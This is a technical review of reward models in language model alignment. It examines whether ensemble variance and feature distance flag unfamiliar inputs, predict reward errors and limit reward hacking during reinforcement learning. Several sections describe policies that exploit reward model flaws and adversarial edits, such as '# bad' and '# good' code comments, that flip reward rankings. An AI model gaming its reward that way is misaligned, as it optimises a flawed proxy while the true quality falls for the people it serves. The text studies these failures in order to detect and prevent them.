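In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether ensemble variance provides any information about unfamiliar inputs that a single network's confidence does not. They trained ten ensembles of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and three more on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Their out-of-distribution data included newly collected versions of the test sets, photographs of the same categories from another source, and images with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog.

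They measured a single network's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the average uncertainty of the members plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. With two classes, these terms are twice the aleatoric and epistemic parts given earlier for preferences.

Variance was higher on the unfamiliar images overall. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the difference almost disappeared. In every comparison, it was either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The unfamiliar images therefore had higher variance overall because each network was unsure about more of them. With exact Bayesian inference in a Gaussian process, by contrast, the variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs even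 after a comparable adjustment.

If reward models behave in the same way, variance cannot be used to distinguish a gap in the data from a matter of taste, which is the use that makes it attractive. If an ensemble rated one pair of responses of each kind as a 60% to 40% preference, its variance would be about the same for both. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using ensembles to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

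Variance did rise on the unfamiliar data, so the result is consistent with a correlation between variance and distance. Holding confidence fixed may also remove part of a real effect. If unfamiliarity makes each network less confident and makes the networks disagree more, then comparing only inputs with equal confidence discards some of the inputs that unfamiliarity affected most.

The finding may also not carry over to rewards because Abe and colleagues measured the variance of probabilities, which shrinks when predictions are confident. If unfamiliar inputs pull the mean reward difference towards zero, the variance of the probability will rise even if the variance of the reward difference stays the same. The variance of rewards therefore needs to be tested separately.

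All the unfamiliar images also belonged to the same categories as the training images, so the experiment is more informative about near-OOD inputs than about text in an unexpected language or a completely new kind of task.

### Missing data or limited capacity

The members of an ensemble also tend to disagree on inputs where a larger network would do better, so variance might measure something other than missing data. For classifiers, averaging the members' probabilities improves the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) by exactly the variance of the members' probabilities. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from using one larger network. Their ensemble of four networks and a single wider network had almost the same overall score, and the two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.77 on a newly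 collected test set. For another pair of designs, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.61.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) derives a similar result for a simplified model of a neural network. Each ensemble member computes D fixed random features of its input and fits a linear layer to them. All members train on the same N examples, and D is larger than N, so each member can fit the examples exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many members equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance across members is then the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that single model's prediction.

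Whether this variance behaves like a distance depends on the features. If they are Gaussian, and the parts of them that the training inputs don't determine are independent of the rest, the variance at an input x is

g(x) × S / (D − N − 1),

where g(x) is the variance a Gaussian process would give at x, and S is a constant that measures the size of the function the infinitely wide model has learned. The variance then ranks inputs exactly as the Gaussian process does.

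We can still infer little about the data from the absolute size of the variance, because it also depends on the number of features. With 100 training examples, increasing the number of features from 201 to 1,101 divides the variance by ten.

Features in real networks are usually not Gaussian. Dern and colleagues tried features built from ReLU units, which are common in neural networks and replace negative values with zero. With six training examples and 200 features, the ensemble variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process variance across the range of inputs. They conclude that variance in such ensembles generally has no standard interpretation as uncertainty, although it can happen to be high far from the data.

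The theory doesn't apply to a linear head with 2,048 weights trained on 60,000 comparisons, because the head has far fewer weights than examples. It fits a fully fine-tuned reward model better, since that has far more weights than examples, but training starts from a pretrained network, not from independent random features. The theory also concerns regression on scores, not comparisons. It shows that variance can be high even when there is training data nearby, but it doesn't predict how variance will behave in a particular reward model.

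### An apparent counterexample

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the only direct conflict between distance and variance in reward models, in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The versions used β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where β controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward.

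Both the DPO comparisons and the reward models' training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses to general requests. To measure distance, Sahoo and colleagues averaged a reward model's next-to-last-layer features over each text. They then took the cosine distance between this average and the mean feature vector of a sample of UltraFeedback responses.

As β rose from its lowest to its highest value, the mean distance fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then to 2.09. Sahoo and colleagues infer that something other than distance drives the disagreement, and suggest that the cause is the lower diversity of the responses.

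Three averages are weak evidence. Even if distance and variance were unrelated, they would have a 1 in 6 chance of falling in exactly opposite orders, because three values have six possible orders. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for an equally perfect ordering between β and reward hacking, but an exact one-sided test on three points cannot give a p-value below 1 in 6. Each average also comes from a single trained policy, so a difference of 0.012 in distance may be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same β.

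The variance estimate is also unreliable. If scores are Gaussian, the sample variance from three models falls between 0.025 and 3.7 times the true variance 95% of the time. Averaging over many responses reduces this noise, but the same three models score every response, so one outlying model can affect every average. Sahoo and colleagues trained the reward models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't determine the constant each model adds to its scores for a given prompt. Some of the reported deviation may therefore come from these constants rather than from preferences.

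Cosine distance can also rank inputs in the opposite order from Mahalanobis distance, because it ignores the length of the feature vector and the spread of the data. In the earlier example, the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.1 along the other diagonal. If the mean is moved to (10, 10), the point (14, 14) lies in the same direction as the mean, so its cosine distance is 0, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16.8. The point (10.5, 9.5) has a larger cosine distance, about 0.001, but a squared Mahalanobis distance of only 5.

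The choice of texts makes even the cosine distance hard to interpret. Every response answered a mathematics problem, while the reference mean came from general requests, so all three policies' responses were probably some distance from the training data. It is unclear whether 0.163 is near or far without the distance of ordinary held-out UltraFeedback responses for comparison.

Response length may also have affected the distances. If the average covers both the prompt and the response, a 100-token prompt makes up half of the average when the response has 100 tokens and a third when it has 200, so policies that differed only in response length could have different distances.

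The distances and the deviations may not describe the same responses. According to the paper's outline of the procedure, the researchers measured distance right after DPO, before the further training on mathematics. The paper reports the deviations with the results of that further training, which changed each policy. The penalty for moving away from the starting point also depended on β in this phase, so the policies may have drifted by different amounts after the distance measurement.

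The proposed explanation also has problems. After DPO, the three policies' word choices were almost equally random, at 0.81 to 0.82 on the paper's entropy measure, which makes a large loss of diversity unlikely. The paper states that a higher β reduces this randomness, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite result. The paper's conclusion attributes reward hacking to responses moving out of the reward model's training distribution, although its measurements showed them moving closer to it.

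The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that variance falls with distance. An analysis of group averages can easily miss how variance relates to distance across individual inputs. Within each of the three policies, the more distant responses could still have had higher variance.

### What a sound test would need

A direct test would need an ensemble of reward models, a varied set of prompts and responses, and measurements of both reward variance and distance from the training data for every input. The inputs should include held-out examples from the training distribution, slightly and very unfamiliar texts, and responses from a policy at several stages of reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 networks, so other researchers could fine-tune ensembles with different pretraining seeds without repeating the pretraining, which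 takes the most compute.

Each member of such an ensemble has its own features, so an input can have a different Mahalanobis distance in each member's feature space. Researchers could put these distances on a common scale and average them. They could also compute the distance using the features of a reward model outside the ensemble, which would show whether the correlation depends on variance and distance coming from the same networks.

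The correlation needs to hold within datasets as well as between them. Suppose a test combines 1,000 ordinary English texts with 1,000 Swahili ones, and every Swahili text has both a larger distance and a higher variance than every English text. Even if distance and variance are unrelated within each language, Spearman's correlation over all 2,000 texts is 0.75. That figure would mean only that both measures separate Swahili from English. Computing the correlation within each language tests whether a somewhat unusual text also has a somewhat higher variance.

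Length could create a correlation within a dataset, because longer responses may have both unusual features and more widely spread scores. Suppose distance and variance have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with length. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of length, is then

(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.06.

Almost all of the apparent relationship would come from length. Comparing responses of similar length would be a useful second check, because the effect of length may not be linear.

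*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports that, across ten reward models, the median variance of the scores for preferred responses exceeded 3.81 on every dataset. Constant offsets between the models' scores could by themselves produce such variance, so the paper also examines the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which removes those offsets. It concludes that the disagreement is genuine. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) makes the same check on ten reward heads attached to a two-billion-parameter Gemma language model and reaches the same conclusion.

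Taking score differences removes the offsets between models but does not correct for unequal scales. If one model's scores are always twice another's, the two models rank every pair identically, but their standard deviation is 0.7 on a difference that they score as 1 and 2, and 3.5 on one that they score as 5 and 10. If unfamiliar responses tend to get extreme scores, variance will rise with distance even though the models always agree on which response is better. Researchers can check for this by dividing each model's score differences by their standard deviation on held-out pairs from the training distribution. They should also report the unscaled results, because the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward reflects the model's confidence.

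Prompts and responses need separate tests, because the prompt's contribution tends to cancel out of reward differences between responses to the same prompt but not out of the Mahalanobis distance. To test responses, researchers can sample several for each prompt and subtract each model's average score for that prompt. Within each prompt, they can then correlate the variance of the remaining scores across models with the responses' distances. To test prompts, they can measure the distance at the end of the prompt and check whether models disagree more about the differences between responses when that distance is larger.

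Noise in the variance limits how high any of these correlations can be. With 25 reward models, researchers can form separate ensembles of five and check how well their variances agree across inputs. If the variances of two such ensembles have a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of the underlying variance would correlate with either one at only about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. A correlation of 0.6 with distance would then be close to the maximum. Researchers could also repeat the test on each ensemble to see whether the result depends on a few unusual models, which they can't learn by adding more texts.

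Finally, the test should compare pairs with the same predicted preference probability, as Abe and colleagues did for images. If variance rises with distance only because predictions move towards 50%, a single reward model provides much of the same information with a fifth of the compute of a five-member ensemble. If variance still rises with distance among pairs with equal probabilities, the ensemble detects unfamiliarity that one model's confidence misses.

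## Are rewards less accurate where distance or variance is high?

Reward models usually rank responses less accurately on unfamiliar inputs, but how much accuracy they lose depends heavily on what has changed. In separate experiments, a small format change reduced accuracy more than translation into another language did, and switching from Reddit posts to news articles did not measurably reduce it. Variance also correlates with error, but in a direct test on language data the rank correlation was at most 0.36. Neither distance nor variance sets an upper limit on the error, because every member of an ensemble can make the same mistake on a response that resembles the training data.

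### Translated text

LeVine and colleagues found that translating both the posts and the summaries cut their English reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 64.4%. They found that this affected the model about as much as randomly changing each word with a probability of around 15%. A French summary shares far fewer words with the training data than an English one with some words changed, so the loss of accuracy didn't match how different the texts looked.

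The energy score, the detector used in the study, followed the drop in accuracy better. Its AUROC was lowest for translated prompts, where accuracy fell least, and highest, at 77.1%, for translated prompts and responses together, where accuracy fell most. But these are averages over whole conditions, so they don't show whether the pairs with the highest energy scores within a condition were the ones the model misranked.

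LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score because it needs only the reward model's outputs. A feature distance also needs the network's internal features and its training data, which developers don't always release. Here the reward model was open and the summarisation data were public, so a distance test on the same pairs seems to have been possible.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would have found errors poorly in this experiment, because the reward model also made many mistakes on familiar text. Suppose half the test pairs are in English and half are fully translated, and a detector flags exactly the translated ones. The model misranks 27.7% of the English pairs and 35.6% of the translated pairs, so the detector flags 56% of the errors but also 47% of the correct rankings. Its AUROC is 100% for detecting translation but only about 55% for detecting errors.

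### Small changes that cause large errors

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes imitated everyday noise, such as typing errors or a paraphrase written by a language model. Others were meant to mislead, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better program and "# good" to every line of the worse one. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy on the altered pairs, whatever their size.

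The researchers also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, a collection of rated open-ended conversations. The table gives the model's accuracy on the original and altered pairs, and the drop in percentage points.

| Type of pair | Original accuracy | Altered accuracy | Loss from paraphrase | Loss from other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
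| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

The model lost the most accuracy on code and mathematics and the least on safety, although HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at any of the three. The losses therefore don't depend only on how unfamiliar the subject was. Part of this difference may come from the changes themselves, which varied between categories.

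A perfect detector of altered text would be more useful for the ordinary chat pairs than for translations. In an even mix of original and altered pairs, it would flag 77% of the errors and 46% of the correct rankings, for an AUROC of about 66%. The model made few mistakes on the original pairs, so a larger share of its mistakes came from the altered ones.

Distance might miss some errors, such as those caused by a change of format. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case. Both formats are common, so neither alone should put a response far from the training data. A distance test would have to detect the combination of a correct argument with the "# Answer" heading, which the features may barely represent.

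Some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%. Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs would lower a reward model's accuracy to no less than 50%, so a lower figure means the model is consistently following a misleading cue.

Wu and colleagues used language models to make some of the changes and cannot guarantee that every paraphrase kept its meaning, so some of the apparent errors may be correct responses to a text whose meaning had changed. However, ranking accuracy doesn't capture all of the instability, because several changes altered the scores drastically but left the ranking intact.

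Heavier rewording of an instruction sometimes makes a model's scores less consistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. On one measure, GPT-5.1's inconsistency was 0.153 when the researchers replaced individual words, 0.204 when they changed the sentence structure, and 0.300 when they switched between describing the action and describing its goal. But the paper treats consistency and accuracy as separate properties, since a model can give the same wrong score for every equivalent wording.

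### Different errors on the same inputs

Distance from the training data cannot determine the error by itself, because models trained on the same data make different errors on the same inputs. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit one has a linear head on the network's features, like most of the models described so far. An implicit one computes the reward from the probability that a language model gives the response:

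r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. This is also the reward that DPO optimises.

They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The explicit models were typically more accurate when the shift was to paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit models did as well or better when it was to mathematics and code.

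The difference comes from how training on one response affects the scores of others. If the features stay fixed, a training step on a comparison changes the explicit reward of another response by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) vᵀd,

where v is that response's feature vector, d is the difference between the features of the two compared responses, and p is the probability that the model gave to the observed preference. A paraphrase with nearly the same features gets nearly the same change. In an implicit model, training acts on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. Feature distance should therefore be a better guide to the errors of explicit reward models.

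Training on one kind of alteration can also make a reward model more accurate on others. Wu and colleagues trained another reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Paraphrases were the only alterations used in training, but the model also did better on most of the other changes. On chat pairs, its accuracy after all the changes was 82.6%, compared with 78.3% for the standard model. Its accuracy on the original pairs was lower, at 90.5% compared with 93.6%.

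Some changes of subject don't measurably reduce a reward model's accuracy. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit and news summaries. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with human labels on 64.8% of the Reddit pairs (±1.6 percentage points) and 65.9% of the news pairs (±3.3 points).

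Reward models can also make errors on ordinary text when the better response depends on what the user wants. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a casual one suits a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop. An eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model ranked 70.0% of the pairs correctly. *RewardUQ* reports that the Skywork series was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so a general shortage of data is unlikely to explain the errors. Distance could flag them only if the features represented how well a response fits its prompt.

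### Does variance predict error?

Gleave and Irving directly tested whether an ensemble disagrees more on pairs where its predictions are worse. Human labels would have made the results harder to interpret, because people may disagree on a pair that the model misranks. So they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, using labels sampled from this reward model.

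The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, but each had a new random final layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. For every test pair, the researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the members' preference probabilities and error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.

Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving call this weak because a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation.

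However, even perfect uncertainty estimates would not have a correlation of 1 with the size of the errors. Uncertainty describes how large an error tends to be, and a particular error can be small by chance. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the pairs and 2 for the other half, and the ensemble estimates the standard deviation correctly for each pair. The rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the size of the error is only 0.35. If the larger standard deviation is 3, it is 0.51.

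A correlation of 0.36 could mean that the uncertainty estimates are poor, or that they are good but the true uncertainty differs little between pairs. To tell which, researchers could group pairs with similar estimated variance and check whether the mean squared error rises in proportion to that variance.

The paper's other experiment, on active learning, gives a more practical reason for doubt. Active learning means choosing which pairs people should label next. If high variance marks gaps in the data, labelling high-variance pairs should improve a reward model faster than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving used several methods to choose 4,096 labels from about 93,000 comparisons, and none did significantly better than random choice. They caution that their task, summarisation, is narrow, and that most pairs in it may be about equally informative.

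They suspect that the members were too similar because all started from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets fine-tuning succeed with little data, but also keeps the members alike. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that shared pretraining does limit an ensemble's diversity.

Gleave and Irving also suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, since the correlation rose with size. But adding members of the same kind mainly reduces noise in the variance estimate, and 42 members already remove most of it. For Gaussian scores, the sample variance has a relative standard error of 100% with three members and 22% with 42. If the true variances typically differ by a factor of about three between pairs, this noise alone could explain the rise in correlation from 0.25 to 0.36. By the same rough calculation, an infinitely large ensemble would reach a correlation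 of only about 0.37. Separately pretrained members seem more promising.

### Ordinary responses and extreme ones

Disagreement between reward models may be informative only when it is unusually high. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained two smaller reward models on its labels, with different random seeds controlling the order of the training data. On responses from the supervised model, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05.

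The researchers also trained a policy to write responses that one of the two models would score high and the other low. On these responses, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that high disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality, but that small differences in disagreement are not very informative about ordinary responses.

Both figures compare disagreement with quality, not error. A bad response that gets a low score has low quality but no error, so the correlation of −0.05 doesn't rule out a link between disagreement and error on ordinary responses. Variance estimated from only two models is also very noisy, which would pull any correlation towards zero.

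The −0.70 correlation depends on how the extreme responses were produced. If the first model gave every response a score of 1 and the second gave each a lower score s, their disagreement would be 1 − s. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward would then be exactly the negative of the correlation between s and gold reward. In that case, −0.70 would mean only that the second model's scores tracked the gold reward fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70.

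In other high-disagreement responses, the first model might be right and the second wrong. The experiment selected against such cases by searching for responses that the first model scored highly and the second did not. The experiment shows that a second model can reveal some of the first model's worst mistakes, but not that high disagreement generally means low quality.

### Confident mistakes

*RewardUQ* measures how often reward models are confidently wrong. Each method gives a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. The model counts as confident about a pair of responses if their intervals don't overlap.

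For example, suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident about 400 of these and 40 of the 200 that it gets wrong. Its error rate is 9% on the confident pairs and 29% on the others. To compare methods, the researchers combine these results into one score:

C_T / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − C_F / (1 − w + 0.2w),

where w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, C_T is the share that are both confident and correct, and C_F is the share that are confident and wrong. In the example, the score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.37. It rewards justified confidence and penalises confident mistakes.

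The comparison covers 20 small heads, eight LoRA members, dropout with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. No method was best throughout. The choice and size of the starting model mattered most.

The Bayesian head and the small heads use fixed features, and both did much better with features from a Skywork reward model than with those from a general-purpose language model. With general-purpose features, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which also adapt the network underneath. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. As models grew, confident correct rankings became more common faster than confident mistakes became rarer.

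These results don't isolate the value of the uncertainty estimate. Two intervals don't overlap when the rewards differ by more than β(u + u′), where u and u′ are the two uncertainties. If u were the same for every response, the confident pairs would be those with the largest difference in reward, and a single reward model could find them. A baseline with constant u would show how much the varying uncertainty adds.

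The researchers also check whether the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability are consistent with how often people prefer the response. The error on this test was below 0.01 for the two model sizes they discuss in detail. But the test penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would pass perfectly even though they are useless to a developer.

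*RewardUQ* does not test whether uncertainty estimates become more or less reliable as inputs move away from the training data. It evaluates on RewardBench, which differs somewhat from the training comparisons, but it does not vary the size of that difference or compare confident mistakes on familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

### Does uncertainty limit the error?

Some methods for training with uncertain rewards assume that the error must be small where uncertainty is low. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states such an assumption explicitly. For an action a in a situation s,

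expected value of |R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h).

Here R̂ is the reward used in training and R* is the true reward. σ_m is the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and the function f increases with both.

The inequality alone is easy to satisfy. If no error is larger than 10, then f = 10 + σ_m + σ_h satisfies it, even if uncertainty is unrelated to error. The assumption is useful only if f is also small when both kinds of disagreement are small, which is in doubt. Singha proves that the method's value estimates converge, but the proof doesn't depend on this assumption. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated walking robots with synthetic annotators, so they provide no evidence that the assumption holds for language reward models.

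A useful limit does exist for the linear model described earlier. If the true reward is θ*ᵀv and the estimate is θ̂ᵀv, then

|θ̂ᵀv − θ*ᵀv| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ*)) × √(vᵀA⁻¹v).

The last factor is the standard deviation of the reward at v. The other factor is the same for every input, so the largest possible error is proportional to that standard deviation.

Low variance implies an accurate reward only if the true reward is a linear function of the features. If two responses have true rewards of 2 and −2 but identical features, any linear head gives them the same reward, so it is wrong by at least 2 on one of them, however small the variance is.

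For ensembles, an exact formula gives a limit in the opposite direction. Let r_k be the score from member k, r̄ the average score and r* the true reward, all with the same zero point. Then

average of (r_k − r*)² = (r̄ − r*)² + average of (r_k − r̄)².

The last term is the ensemble's variance. The members' average squared error is at least as large as this variance and can be far larger. If five members score a response 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 when its true reward is 0, the variance is 0.02, but the average squared error is 9.02.

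Variance can be high even when the average score is right. If the five scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and the true reward is 0, the variance is 2, but the average has no error because the individual errors cancel. If the members share an error b and have independent errors with variance v, the expected squared error of the average of K members is b² + v/K. With 42 members, the independent errors contribute only v/42.

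Variance then predicts the error of the average mainly if the shared errors happen to be large where the members disagree. This may be another reason Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation, because they compared variance with the error of the ensemble's combined prediction.

Patterns in the training comparisons can lead all members of an ensemble to make the same error. If most correct solutions in the training data have boxed answers, every member may learn to reward the box. They could then all give a high score to a wrong solution with a boxed answer. That solution's distance from the training data could also be small, because boxed answers are common there.

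## Can either signal catch reward overoptimisation during training?

Reward overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, happens when training keeps raising the learned reward while the true quality of responses falls. In experiments, subtracting either signal from the reward has helped limit this. A penalty on ensemble variance reduced or prevented overoptimisation in small models, and penalties on feature distance improved policies with seven or eight billion parameters. The evidence that distance can detect overoptimised responses is weaker. Distance has identified repetitive, evasive and off-topic text, but the clearest results come from a reward model with specially compressed features.

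### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Training favours the responses that a reward model overrates, because they score highest. If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that exploits one of them should get ordinary scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

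- Mean optimisation uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average score minus c times the variance, where c sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five models give one response the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all five give another response 4.5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so mean optimisation ranks the first response higher. The worst-case rule gives the first response its lowest score, 4. The variance penalty with c = 0.5 subtracts half its variance of 4 from its average, which leaves 3. The second response still scores 4.5 under both conservative rules because the models agree on it, so both rank it higher.

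The rules work properly only if the models' scores share a zero point. If an arbitrary offset puts one model's scores ten points below the rest, that model will nearly always supply the lowest score, and the other four will rarely affect the result. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the average but quadruples the variance, so a value of c that suits one ensemble can be far too strong for another.

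Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with seven billion parameters to measure overoptimisation and to label pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on these labels. The members of each ensemble shared a pretrained network and differed only in the random weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, they gave 25% of the pairs the wrong label to imitate human disagreement.

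The first test used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Even with n = 12,500, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. The average showed overoptimisation only with noisy labels. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to 30% higher than those of single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to 75% higher.

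They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The conservative rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

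### What variance adds to averaging

Averaging several models cancels some of their individual errors, so an ensemble can improve results even without using its variance. With clean labels and best-of-n sampling, the plain average improved results about as much as the two conservative rules. The variance was more useful with noisy labels and during reinforcement learning.

Later results from Miao and colleagues suggest that this advantage is unreliable. They compared policies trained with their own reward model against policies trained with each kind of ensemble, using GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, with Mistral 7B as the base model, their policy beat the mean ensemble by 40.3% to 20.2%, the variance-penalised ensemble by 49.7% to 19.6%, and the worst-case ensemble by 55.5% to 16.0%, with ties making up the rest. The mean ensemble therefore seems to have been the strongest of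 the three. It also did best with Qwen2.5-7B, but the worst-case ensemble did best with Llama2-7B, and the three were about equal with Llama3-8B. These rankings are indirect, since the ensemble policies were not compared with one another.

A variance penalty also cannot remove errors that all the ensemble members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. A gold reward model can hide such errors. If it overrates long answers, the smaller models trained on its labels will too, and the gold score will not fall as the answers get longer.

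### Penalising distance in an ordinary reward model

An ensemble needs several reward models in memory throughout training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead compute the uncertainty from the last-layer features v of a single model:

U(v) = b √(vᵀM⁻¹v), where M = λI + sum of vᵢvᵢᵀ.

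The sum covers every preferred and rejected response in the preference data, b is a constant, and λ keeps the matrix invertible. The formula gives a multiple of the standard deviation that the linear model described earlier would give if it had learned from individual scores. It is close to a Mahalanobis distance, but measures from the zero vector instead of the training mean. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, before reinforcement learning begins, so each new response needs little extra computation.

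To support the formula, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward error is at most U(v) plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, which behaves almost like a linear model during training. The constant allows for error in the features and is the same for every response, so the researchers leave it out when they compare responses. If the constant is large, however, a small U(v) does not guarantee a small error.

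Another problem with the theorem is that M counts each response as separate evidence, while training uses only the differences between responses. In the earlier two-dimensional example, prompts varied along (1, 1) and responses to the same prompt varied along (1, −1). The 100 comparisons contain 200 responses, so with b = 1 and λ = 1, U² is 0.005 at (1, 1) and 0.095 at (1, −1). But the comparisons give no information about the reward weight along (1, 1), so the error can exceed the claimed limit.

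This flaw matters less during reinforcement learning than it might seem, because errors that depend only on the prompt don't affect which responses the policy learns to produce. Counting each response separately also makes U(v) a better test of whether a text resembles the training data.

To test the formula, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, with 30% of the labels flipped. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, to provoke severe overoptimisation, and recorded the policy's responses every ten steps. On both tasks, replying as an assistant and summarising Reddit posts, U(v) generally rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward widened.

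The final version of *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* also reports correlations between uncertainty and the gap in reward. The correlation was positive for U(v) and for the variance of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. It was much weaker for the variance of three 3-billion-parameter models, and negative on the summaries.

Part of the positive correlation may arise because the gap and U(v) both grew during training. Any quantity that increases as the policy changes, such as the number of steps, would also correlate with the gap. The result for the smaller ensemble shows that such a correlation is not guaranteed. A signal that rises with the average error may be good enough for deciding when to stop training, but a penalty on individual responses has to separate overrated responses from sound ones in the same batch.

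### One penalty for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty based on U(v) from each response's reward, and also developed a milder method called AdvPO. Their method considers all reward weights that are plausible given the data, and finds the set that makes the policy's average reward lowest relative to some reference responses. The policy then trains against those weights. The result is equivalent to subtracting

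b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

from the policy's average reward, where g is the mean feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. AdvPO therefore penalises the distance between two averages. Both averages cover the same prompts, so anything the prompts contribute on their own cancels.

To see why this is milder, suppose half the policy's responses lie 5 units from the reference mean in one direction and the other half lie 5 units away in the opposite direction. The average distance of a response is 5, but the policy's mean equals the reference mean, so AdvPO's penalty is zero. A zero penalty is correct if the reward is linear, because a weight error that raises one half's reward lowers the other half's by the same amount. But if the reward model overrates both very long and very short responses, the errors add up, and AdvPO can't detect them from the average length.

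The researchers then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives wins and losses. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Policy | Opponent | Assistant replies | Summaries |
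|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response's distance | Ordinary PPO | 33.5% to 27.0% | 50% to 30% |
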